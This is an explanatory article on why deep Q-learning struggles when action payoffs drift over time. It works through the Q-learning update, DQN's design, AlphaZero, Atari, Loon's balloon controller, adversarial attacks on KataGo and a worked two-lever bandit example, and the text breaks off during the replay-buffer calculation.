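# Limits of deep Q-learning when the payoffs of actions drift over time

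## Deep Q-learning and payoffs that drift

Deep Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A neural network predicts how much reward each action will bring in the long run, and the program usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Christopher Watkins introduced the underlying algorithm, Q-learning, in 1989. The standard deep version is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2015 and trained to play Atari video games from screen pixels.

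An Atari game keeps the same rules throughout training, but traffic, prices, server loads and attackers' tactics change over time. The payoff of an action is its long-run value in a given situation. Payoff drift is a gradual or sudden change over time in the payoff of the same action in the same observed situation. An environment is stationary if its reward rules and transition probabilities do not change with time. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019), traffic signal control is not stationary, and reinforcement learning makes worse decisions there as a result.

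### The Q-learning update

A parcel van has to cross a city. At each junction it can follow the ring road or drive through the centre. The *state* is what the program knows about the situation, such as which junction the van is at and which parcels are still on board. The *action* is the road it takes next. The *reward* is a number the program receives after each action, here the negative of that stretch's cost in euros (driver's time, fuel and tolls). A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward received k steps from now by γᵏ.

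The payoff of taking the ring road is then the immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that the van can expect afterwards if it goes on choosing well. The program does not know this number. It keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action, the Q-value Q(s, a), and corrects one of them after each stretch of road:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the van was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it reached. The maximum is taken over all actions b available in s′, so it is the program's current estimate of the best it can do from there. The step size α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error in square brackets that each update corrects. Suppose the Q-value for the ring road is −20, the stretch costs 6 euros, the best Q-value at the next junction is −10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The new estimate is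 −6 − 9 = −15, which is 5 higher than the old one, so the Q-value moves a tenth of the way, to −19.5.

The update needs no map or model of traffic. It uses the program's own estimate for the next junction. This is called bootstrapping, and it means that when a toll appears at the far end of the city, its effect on the estimates spreads back to the depot one junction at a time.

### What the convergence theorem requires

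Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that with probability 1 these estimates converge to the payoffs of the best policy. The theorem asks for rewards that stay within some bound and for a learner that tries every action in every state infinitely often. For each pair of state and action, the step sizes must also satisfy

Σ α = ∞ and Σ α² < ∞

so that they add up to enough to travel from any starting guess, yet shrink fast enough for the noise to average out. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on qualifies. A constant step of 0.1 does not.

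The requirement that matters most for drift is in the description of the task, not in that list. The mean reward and the probabilities of the next state must depend only on the state and the action, not on time. Otherwise, there is no single number for a Q-value to converge to.

The proof makes it easy to see what goes wrong. Watkins and Dayan picture a deck of cards. Each card records one experience (state, action, reward, next state), with the newest on top, and the bottom card holds the initial guesses. To simulate an action, a player deals from the top until a card with the right state and action turns up, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α, the step size used for that experience. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state it records and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and keeps looking. The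 Q-values are exactly the optimal payoffs of this card game, and as the deck grows, the game's average rewards and transitions approach those of the real world.

The convergence proof for tabular Q-learning builds an imaginary card game from the learner's experience, with one card for each step. The learned Q-values are optimal for this game, and the game's payoffs and transition probabilities approach the real ones because every card comes from the same environment. Suppose a van is learning routes through a city, and the ring road gains a toll halfway up the deck. The Q-values are still optimal for the card game, but the game now mixes steps from before and after the toll, while the van drives only in the city with the toll.

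Drift also affects the other two requirements, that every action be tried endlessly and that the steps shrink. In a fixed world, the tries can be as sparse as one likes, because an estimate from March is still good in November and the theorem requires only that the tries never stop. Once payoffs move, the estimate for an action is only as current as its last try. The program neglects the actions it rates poorly, so it is likely to miss an improvement in one of them. Shrinking steps are harmful when payoffs drift. With steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, all past tries carry equal weight regardless of age, and each new try moves the estimate less than the one before, so the estimate lags further and further behind a payoff that keeps moving. A constant step allows tracking, meaning that the estimate continues to follow a moving payoff, but it gives up convergence.

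The theorem also assumes a look-up table with a separate entry for each state and action. Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge with other representations, and a neural network is one. In *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2018) call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and learning from other policies' data the "deadly triad", because it can make learning diverge. DQN uses all three, so it has no guarantee of convergence even in a stationary environment and relies on practical measures to keep training stable.

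### The parts of DQN

Neural networks train best on independent samples from an unchanging source. In reinforcement learning, consecutive experiences resemble each other, and the program visits different states as its policy improves. This shift in the data happens in any game, even when the rules never change. Mnih and colleagues designed DQN to reduce the shift, and each part of DQN does so by keeping something fixed.

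The network takes in the last four screen images, in greyscale at 84 by 84 pixels, passes them through three convolutional layers and a layer of 512 units, and outputs one Q-value per action. Training reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target r + γ · max Q(s′, b), with γ at 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. This method assumes that the correct Q-values for the same four images never change. It also assumes that the network can learn as well late in training as early on, which plasticity loss undermines. The learning rate stays at 0.00025 throughout, which violates the theorem's requirement that step sizes shrink but is an advantage when payoffs drift.

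The replay buffer stores the latest million transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. At 15 decisions per second of play, that is about 18.5 hours of Atari. After every four steps, DQN trains on 32 transitions drawn at random, which avoids training on runs of similar consecutive transitions and lets it use each one several times. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) calculates that with these settings the oldest data in the buffer come from a policy 250,000 updates old.

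Old data in the replay buffer can hurt performance even when the rules are fixed. Fedus and colleagues tested this on 14 Atari games with Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN. They kept the buffer's capacity at a million transitions and varied the age of the oldest policy that had generated data in it. When that policy was 2.5 million updates old, the median result was 57 percent worse than the baseline; when it was 25,000 updates old, the median was 17 percent better. In a comparison with a larger buffer, two games with very rare rewards went against this pattern because the newest policies seldom found the reward.

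A replay buffer assumes that what followed an action in the past would follow it now. In a fixed game, old transitions remain accurate because the same action in the same state could still have the same result, even though the policy that chose it is out of date. Once the payoffs change, the assumption fails and the old transitions no longer describe the game correctly. Watkins and Dayan noted a milder form of this problem in 1992, when they observed that a learner that reuses old episodes is biased towards the particular sample it has seen.

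The target network is a second copy of the network that supplies the term max Q(s′, b) in the target. DQN refreshes it only every 10,000 steps. Without it, each update would shift the target that the network is being trained to match. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats each interval between refreshes as one round of fitted Q-iteration, an older method that turns the problem into a series of ordinary regressions. DQN therefore assumes that future values are stable enough for estimates up to 10,000 steps old to be good enough to use in the target.

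DQN uses epsilon-greedy exploration, taking a random action with probability ε (epsilon) and the best-rated action otherwise. In a training run of 50 million steps, epsilon falls linearly from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps and then stays there. This schedule concentrates exploration in the first 2 percent of the run, on the assumption that what the program learns then will stay true. Afterwards, with ten possible actions, the program tries each low-rated action about once in a hundred visits to a state.

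Finally, Mnih and colleagues clipped every reward to the range from −1 to +1. Clipping limits the size of the errors and makes it easier to use the same learning rate for many games, but *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that it introduces a bias. Clipping also discards differences in size beyond 1, which the program may later need. If the reward for an outcome falls from −1 to −100, the clipped reward stays at −1, so the program treats a rare, heavy loss as a small one.

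DQN can train on old experience because Q-learning is *off-policy*. In the terms of Singh et al., an off-policy algorithm may update its estimates using actions other than those it carried out, as Q-learning does when it takes the maximum over b in its update. An *on-policy* algorithm learns only from what its current policy does. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used on-policy method, adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and uses each batch of new data briefly before discarding it. Its training data are therefore never far out of date, which should help when payoffs drift. However, PPO has to collect new data for every round of learning, and its loss function, as Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe it, prevents abrupt changes of policy, which is a drawback when payoffs change abruptly. PPO also gets no new data about an action that its policy has stopped taking.

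### Kinds of payoff drift

If the city puts a toll on the ring road, the van still arrives at the same junction but pays more to get there, so the reward rule has changed. If roadworks instead force traffic off the ring road one exit early, the reward for that stretch may be the same, but the action now leads somewhere else, so the transition probabilities, or dynamics, have changed. In both cases, the change also affects the payoffs of earlier actions. For example, every earlier turn that leads towards the toll loses payoff, even though the turn itself is the same.

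Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, name three further places where a change can occur: the states in which episodes begin, the sensors that turn states into observations, and the hardware or software that carries out the policy. A faulty traffic sensor that reports a clear road during a jam produces payoff drift, because the same observation now goes with a different payoff. A new depot across town need not produce drift, because the van starts from junctions it seldom visited before but the payoffs stay the same.

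Research on data streams distinguishes *virtual drift*, in which new inputs appear but the old answers remain right, from *real drift*, in which the same input needs a new answer. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that earns 10 points for touching a certain object. The drift is virtual if the robot is then shown an unfamiliar object that it should leave alone, and real if it is punished for touching the original one. Payoff drift is real drift, and a memory of old examples can do harm here. Cossu and colleagues warn that methods which try to satisfy past and present examples together may receive incompatible signals and never converge.

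How a change unfolds matters as much as what it affects. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) models abrupt change, in which one set of rewards and transitions suddenly replaces another. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) models gradual change, in which a hidden parameter follows a noisy sine wave and alters the dynamics. This change also recurs, because the wave repeats. That makes deleting old data risky, since experience from last winter that is misleading in July becomes useful again in December.

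Theorists often measure total change by a *variation budget*. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines this as the largest difference in rewards between consecutive episodes, summed over all such pairs, with a separate sum for transitions. A single jump of 1 in a reward uses the same budget as a thousand steps of 0.001 in the same direction. But the jump produces large, obvious errors, while no single small step stands out from the noise.

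Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, point out that two agents may have similar average rewards even though one recovers immediately after each change and the other fails catastrophically, then makes up for it between changes.

### Observed and hidden causes

Traffic in the city centre is slow at eight in the morning and fast at eleven. If the van's state contains only its junction and its parcels, the payoff of driving through the centre rises and falls all day, and the Q-value either keeps changing to follow it or settles on a useless average. Adding the hour to the state solves this problem, because the same junction at eight and at eleven becomes two states, each with its own steady payoff. A fixed policy can then choose the ring road at eight and the centre at eleven, even if learning stops before deployment.

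Whether a problem is non-stationary therefore depends on what the program observes, and movement alone does not make it so. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, obstacles shift by one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The scene keeps changing, but nothing has drifted because the rule stays the same. If the obstacles begin to move at random, or two cells at a time, the dynamics have changed.

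When the cause of the drift is hidden, a program can sometimes infer it from recent history. If a van meets three traffic jams in a row, that is good evidence of rush hour, even without a clock. DQN's four stacked images provide a very short history, enough to show which way a ball is flying. In any game that needs a longer memory, outcomes depend on something outside those images. Recurrent networks carry information over longer periods.

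Even a long history can fail to reveal a change. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and sees its position through a camera. The probability then drops to 0.3, and at the same time the camera starts swapping left and right. The agent's first observation is still "left" 70 percent of the time, so it can detect the change only by moving.

Drift is harder to handle when other learners cause it. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues explain that when several agents learn at once, each agent's rewards and transitions depend on what all the others do, so its environment changes whenever another agent's policy does. A complete state would have to include the other agents' policies, which a bidder in an auction or a defender of a network normally cannot see.

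Adding the calendar date to the state formally fixes the payoffs for each state, even when the causes of their drift are hidden. But the convergence theorem also requires every action to be tried infinitely often in every state, and each date occurs only once. The hour of the day helps the van because the same hours recur every day. If a change happens once and never reverses, the program has to keep learning or somebody has to retrain it.

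## Successes with fixed payoffs in Go, Atari and balloon flight

Some of the best-known reinforcement learning programs never had to learn after deployment. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and a controller that steered balloons through the stratosphere both ran as frozen policies, which were trained beforehand and not updated afterwards. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) explains why this was enough. The environments were stationary or easy to simulate accurately, or the deployments were so short or so local that drift had little effect. The rules of Go and Atari games are stationary, but balloon flight is harder to account for because the wind keeps changing.

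### Go

AlphaGo used a tree search that combined a policy network, which gives a probability for each possible move, with a separate value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. It never learned Q-values, so it did not use deep Q-learning, although people often say it did, perhaps because DeepMind built both AlphaGo and DQN. AlphaGo learned first from records of human games and then from games against itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and merged the two networks into one. AlphaZero kept the single network and extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) notes that the single network saves computation.

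The method is clearest in AlphaZero, which *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes in full. The network takes a position s and outputs a list of move probabilities p and a prediction v of the final result. Before each move in training, the program simulates 800 lines of play from the current position. Each line favours moves that the search has seldom tried, to which the network gives a high probability, and that have led to good positions on average. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes that value in the averages for the moves that led there. The program then turns the visit counts for the possible moves into a new set of probabilities, π, and picks its move from them.

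When the game ends, the rules give a result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network gave a position 0.4 and the player went on to win, the error is 0.6 and the term is 0.36. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. Because the search usually finds better moves than the network alone, copying it improves the network, and a better network improves the next search. The last term keeps the weights small, and c sets how strongly it does so.

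Unlike DQN, whose training target includes the network's own estimate of future reward, AlphaZero trains its value estimate v towards the actual result of a finished game, so it needs no target network. AlphaZero's search keeps an average value for each move, which textbooks often write as Q, but the program computes this average during the search and does not train the network to output it.

Go suits this method unusually well. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules, so it could work out the position after any sequence of moves, recognise when a game had ended and score it without error. It set the probability of every illegal move to zero. Only hardware limited how much it could practise, and it played 21 million training games of Go in 34 hours, generated on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. It then won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that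 had trained for three days. In chess, it beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program, in 28 of 100 games and drew the other 72.

The opponent did change during training, because in self-play the program plays against itself and keeps improving. A crude trap that wins in the first hour will lose by the tenth, so the payoff of setting it against the current opponent drifts, as it does whenever several agents learn at once. But the rule that scores a finished game stays the same, and so does the result of a position under perfect play by both sides, since Go has no dice and no hidden information. The program is therefore improving towards a fixed target, even though its opponent changes. AlphaZero also generates its games with the latest version of the network, which keeps the training data close to the current standard of play.

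AlphaZero's training procedure is general, but the values it produces apply to only one set of rules. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. If the rules of Go changed substantially, someone would have to run the training again.

### Atari

Deep Q-learning itself succeeded on Atari games. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested DQN on 49 games, including the shooter River Raid, Boxing and the racing game Enduro. They used the same network design and settings for every game, and gave the program only the screen, the score and the number of available actions. Training on each game took 50 million steps, which cover 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play.

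DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. For the comparison with people, Mnih and colleagues hired a professional games tester, who played without sound, and put every score on a scale from 0 (random play) to 100 (the tester):

100 × (DQN score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

DQN scored above 75 on 29 games, which is the basis for the phrase "human-level control", but it fell short of that mark on the other 20. It did badly where a player has to plan far ahead, as in Montezuma's Revenge. But in Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of a brick wall and send the ball behind it, where the ball knocks out many bricks without further help. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that performance deteriorated severely when the researchers switched off experience replay.

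A game cartridge contains a fixed program, so hitting a target earns the same points on the first day of training and on the thirty-eighth. The enemy ships in Space Invaders speed up as they come down, but by the same rule in every game. DQN's replay buffer and its heavy early exploration both depend on the rules staying fixed.

More training did not reliably make DQN better. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) tested it again on 60 games, with a setting that sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the program chose. DQN achieved its highest score at 200 million frames in only 35 of the games. In the other 25, it had done better at an earlier checkpoint of 10, 50 or 100 million frames. A simpler learner, which used hand-designed features in place of a deep network, achieved its own highest score at 200 million frames in 50 of the 60. Some of DQN's variation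 will be noise, but the comparison suggests that a deep Q-learner can get worse even when the payoffs stay fixed, so a falling score in later cases does not prove that the payoffs drifted.

### Balloon flight

Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used high-altitude balloons to bring internet access to remote places until it closed in 2021. Its balloons could not propel themselves sideways. They could rise, sink or stay at the same height, and they steered by moving between heights where the wind blew in different directions. Their main task was station-keeping, or staying within 50 km of a fixed point on the ground. Marc Bellemare and colleagues described a learned controller for this task in *Nature* in 2020.

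The controller used distributional Q-learning, according to Salvatore Candido, Loon's chief technology officer, in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). For each action, ordinary DQN estimates the average total of the discounted rewards that may follow, while a distributional version estimates how those totals are spread out. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies the variant as QR-DQN (quantile regression DQN), whose network outputs a set of quantiles for each action. To learn the 90 percent quantile, for example, training penalises a guess that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the guess settles where nine outcomes in ten fall below it.

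Suppose that climbing and staying put have the same average payoff, but climbing is riskier because the wind is uncertain. DQN would give both actions the same Q-value, while QR-DQN also represents the difference in risk. Standard QR-DQN still chooses the action with the highest average payoff, so it is no more cautious than DQN. It helps in practice because its richer predictions tend to help the network learn.

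Bellemare and colleagues based the reward directly on the task. They gave the controller the full reward while the balloon was within 50 km of the station and less the further it drifted outside. They deducted some reward for using power because the solar panels and batteries also ran the communications equipment.

The controller trained entirely in simulation, over tens of millions of simulated flight hours. The simulated winds came from historical weather records, to which the researchers added random noise to represent forecast errors. A balloon measures the wind only where it is and where it has just been, so it has to rely on forecasts for every other height. The controller's input included this uncertainty. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) presents a public simulator of the same task. In it, the program receives a wind estimate for each height, which combines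 the forecast with the balloon's own measurements, and a number for the estimate's uncertainty, so it can learn when to climb towards a promising wind.

The engineers then froze the network and flew it. During flight, the control system only had to feed the latest observations through the network, minute by minute, inside a separate safety layer. The engineers compared the learned controller with StationSeeker, which Candido and others had spent years tuning by hand. In July 2019, one balloon with each controller flew over Peru, and the one with the learned controller stayed closer to its target throughout. A longer test used a group of balloons over the Pacific, at a location where StationSeeker was known to do very well. It lasted 39 days and covered nearly 3,000 flight hours. The learned controller kept its balloons in range more often and used less power. *Seasonal Station-Keeping* reports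 that it kept them within 50 km of the target about 55 percent of the time.

StationSeeker headed straight for the centre of the circle, often overshot and had to turn back. The learned controller drifted slowly near the edge, which kept it in range for longer.

One pair of balloons over Peru is weak evidence. The Pacific test is much stronger evidence, and Candido, who reports both tests, had helped build the controller that lost. But 39 days is too short to show how an ageing pump or a lasting change in wind patterns would affect a frozen policy.

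The controller could handle constantly changing winds because its state included them, much as adding the hour to the van's state captured the rush hour. The payoff of climbing at a given place and height can change within hours, so payoffs would drift severely for a controller whose state included only its position. For this controller, climbing was worth as much in December as in July if the winds, battery charge and distance from the station were the same. The station did not move, and the balloon's physics stayed close to the simulator's. The remaining problem was error in the wind estimates, for which the noise had prepared the controller.

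*High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested a planner that uses this information without learning a policy. The planner calculates a good sequence of altitude changes from wind forecasts and a simplified model of the balloon's motion, and replans often as conditions change. In the public simulator, it increased the time within range by up to 24 percent over Loon's learned controller, or 1.8 hours a day. Nobody has shown the same gain in the real stratosphere, but the result suggests that the balloon flights owed much of their success to good forecasts and a good model of the balloon.

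### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

A program can be unreliable even when payoffs are fixed. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play, as AlphaZero does, and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position, and did so during its own search to predict KataGo's replies.

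The adversary first learned to steer KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9 percent of games this way against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a hard-coded rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a worse exploit, the *cyclic attack*, in which KataGo builds a large ring of stones, fails to detect that the ring is in danger and loses all of it at once.

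The adversary used the cyclic attack to win 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Visits measure how much a program searches before it moves. At 4,096, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. Yet it loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start.

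KataGo's predictions gave almost no warning that the ring of stones would be captured. For most of a typical game, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent, and the estimate often dropped sharply just one move before the capture.

The payoffs had not drifted in this case. A ring of stones that is about to be captured has the same value in every game of Go, and KataGo's estimate of that value had always been wrong. Self-play had rarely produced such positions, so the error did no harm until an opponent deliberately created them. This is virtual drift, since only the inputs are new. A frozen network cannot correct this error either, so an opponent can keep beating it in the same way.

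The obvious remedy is to show KataGo the attack during training. In December 2022, its developers began starting 0.08 percent of self-play games from cyclic positions, and by May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. *Beyond the Board*, an account of this work from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports another result at a higher search level.

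| Defence | New attack | KataGo-style program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| Same, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Same, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| Same, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
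| Same, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its input included the forbidden moves.

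Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the latest KataGo. The final version of KataGo reliably beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. It then lost 81 percent of games at 512 visits to an adversary trained with less than 5 percent as much computing power. To a human player, the new rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to defend against. KataGo had evidently learned to recognise particular rings without learning what makes a ring vulnerable.

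KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might make it poor at judging a large ring of stones. To test whether this caused the vulnerability, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a different type of network, and it was vulnerable too. They now suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that play as it does.

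The defences had some success. The adversary that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096, and most attacks took more compute to train. More training of this kind might eventually make attacks take too much compute to be worthwhile, but for now each defence stops the attacks it was built for and fails against new ones. Tseng and colleagues suggest, among other things, a defender that keeps updating while an opponent is trying to learn its weaknesses, which would mean giving up the frozen policy.

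### From games to military command

In a report on its work in 2020, the US Army Research Laboratory observed that deep reinforcement learning had outperformed human champions at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and inferred that it could help to command fast-moving military operations. The inference is somewhat plausible because both games, like war, hide part of the situation from each player and require long, complex plans.

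Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) examined the idea for the US Department of Defense in *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, a RAND Corporation report. They focused especially on "broad" applications, in which a large process with many steps leads to a few weighty decisions by a commander. They concluded that larger applications need more training data and larger simulations, and make it harder to define exactly what the program should learn. For anything but narrow tasks, the data needed may exceed what the department can supply. They found published solutions to many of the individual problems, but none that would deal with all the problems a broad application is likely to have. They also doubted that people would trust a program whose decisions cover more than a human can reasonably check.

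These difficulties arise largely because a military campaign lacks the advantages of Go. AlphaZero's simulator was exact because the rules define the game completely. A simulator of a military campaign is an imperfect model, and a program that trains in it will learn the model's mistakes too. Go also ends in an undisputed result, while a commander has to weigh lives, time and ground against one another. The government may change its priorities during the campaign, which would change the payoffs even if nothing on the battlefield had changed.

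CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned during the COVID-19 pandemic that machine learning struggles most where other people have an incentive to subvert it, and that even a temporary failure can be catastrophic in war. The KataGo results support this warning. Go has fixed rules and an exact simulator, and KataGo had millions of practice games, yet an opponent who played badly still beat it almost every time. A record of beating champions measures how a program does against opponents who are trying to play well, not against an enemy who only needs to find one thing it gets wrong.

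The balloons are a better precedent than Go for work outside games, because their successful transfer from simulation required a narrow task, a fixed goal and forecasts of the one thing that kept changing. Bunch and colleagues likewise advise the department to begin with smaller problems and to establish first what reinforcement learning would add to existing technology. CSET considers machine learning safest where fresh data keep arriving to update the model and no single decision carries high stakes, which is nearly the opposite of a commander's situation, where decisions are few and weighty.

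## Two actions with changing payoffs, worked in numbers

Unlike AlphaZero and Loon's balloon controller, a program whose payoffs drift for hidden reasons has to keep learning, and its Q-values lag behind the payoffs they estimate. A problem small enough to solve by hand shows how large this lag is.

A program pulls one of two levers at every step and receives the reward immediately. It then faces the same two levers again, so this is a *bandit* problem, which has only one state. The discount factor is 0 at first, so a lever's payoff is its average reward. The program stores its two Q-values in a table instead of using a neural network, so none of the delays below come from a network's difficulty in learning.

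### Following a falling payoff

Suppose the program keeps pulling the left lever, whose payoff falls by v at every step. Each reward also contains random noise with standard deviation σ, independent from one step to the next. With a discount factor of 0 and a constant step size α, the Q-learning update is

Q ← Q + α · (r − Q)

Let e be the average error, meaning the Q-value minus the true payoff. Each update removes a fraction α of the error, and then the payoff drops by another v:

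e ← (1 − α) · e + v

The error stops growing when the two effects balance, at αe = v. It then stays at v/α, so the Q-value equals the payoff from 1/α steps ago.

A larger α shortens the lag but lets in more noise. Each update multiplies the variance of the old noise by (1 − α)² and adds α²σ² from the new reward, so the variance settles at

α²σ² / (1 − (1 − α)²) = ασ² / (2 − α)

The mean squared error is the squared lag plus this variance. For small α the variance is close to ασ²/2, which gives

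v²/α² + ασ²/2

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives −2v²/α³ + σ²/2 = 0, so the best step size is approximately

α = (4v²/σ²)^(1/3)

For v = 0.001 and σ = 1, this comes to about 0.016, and the lag is about 0.063. The table compares this value with other choices. The last column gives the root mean squared error, a typical error that combines lag and noise.

| Learner | Lag | Standard deviation of noise | Typical error |
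|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| α = 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| α = 0.001 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Plain average of 10,000 rewards | 5 | 0.01 | 5 |

Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on produce a plain average of all past payoffs. When the payoff drifts by v per pull, this average lags the current payoff by v(n − 1)/2 after n pulls. It has the least noise of any learner in the table but by far the largest error.

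To measure the reward lost to the lag, suppose the right lever gives a constant reward, which the program is given in advance, and the left lever's reward starts 5 higher. The left lever becomes the worse choice after 5,000 steps. Ignoring noise, the program that averages switches only at step 10,000, when the left lever's reward is 5 below the right's, and has lost 12,500 in reward by then. The program with α = 0.016 switches about 63 steps late and loses about 2.

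Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, proved a bound on the total squared error that holds however the target moves. For the falling lever, it reduces to the two terms above plus a one-time error from a bad starting guess. Khodadadian also proved a lower bound for Gaussian noise and moderate drift. Under those conditions, no method can beat the best constant step size by more than a constant factor, even if it uses later rewards to estimate earlier payoffs. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 8,000, so they establish how the error scales but only loosely constrain its size.

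At the best step size, the typical error is proportional to the cube root of v, so a payoff has to drift eight times more slowly for the error to halve. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, found the same cube-root scaling for the much wider class of problems with a smooth, bowl-shaped loss that has a single minimum. They also found that a learner reaches its best accuracy sooner if it starts with large steps and reduces them in stages to the tuned value, without going below it. A neural network's loss is not bowl-shaped, so these results are only a guide for DQN.

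The formula for α also requires v and σ, which are seldom available to a program. If the drift speeds up tenfold, to 0.01 per step, the lag at α = 0.016 rises to 0.63. The best step size is then 0.074, with a lag of 0.14. Mnih and colleagues trained DQN with RMSProp, an adaptive optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. When a payoff starts to move faster, the errors and gradients grow, so RMSProp reduces the step size when it should increase it. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) demonstrates this on a one-dimensional tracking problem much like the lever, where RMSProp raised the step size when it should have lowered it, and vice versa. IDBD, a method that learns the step size itself, followed the best value accurately. Momentum, also common in neural network training, carries part of each earlier update forward. *On the Provable Suboptimality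 of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (2026) proves that this can also be a handicap when the target moves.

Khodadadian's remedy is to run several trackers side by side, with step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and to give more weight to those that have predicted best. To score them, the program needs unbiased observations of the current target. Each reward from a lever is such an observation, but in a game where the payoff includes rewards hundreds of steps away, none is readily available.

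These results also depend on the assumption that noise is independent. In most reinforcement learning tasks, errors in consecutive rewards have the same sign, because a lucky or unlucky situation lasts many steps. If consecutive errors have a correlation of 0.9 that fades geometrically with distance, Khodadadian's noise term grows 19-fold. The best step size for the falling lever then drops to about 0.006, and the lag rises to about 0.17.

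### A replay buffer full of old rewards

DQN trains on random samples from its last million transitions, so given enough training its Q-value approaches the average reward in the buffer. Suppose the left lever has always paid +1 and the program has pulled it for long enough to fill the buffer. The lever then begins to pay −1, while the right lever pays 0. After k more pulls, the buffer holds k rewards of −1 and 1,000,000 − k rewards of +1. Their average is

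1 − 2k / 1,000,000

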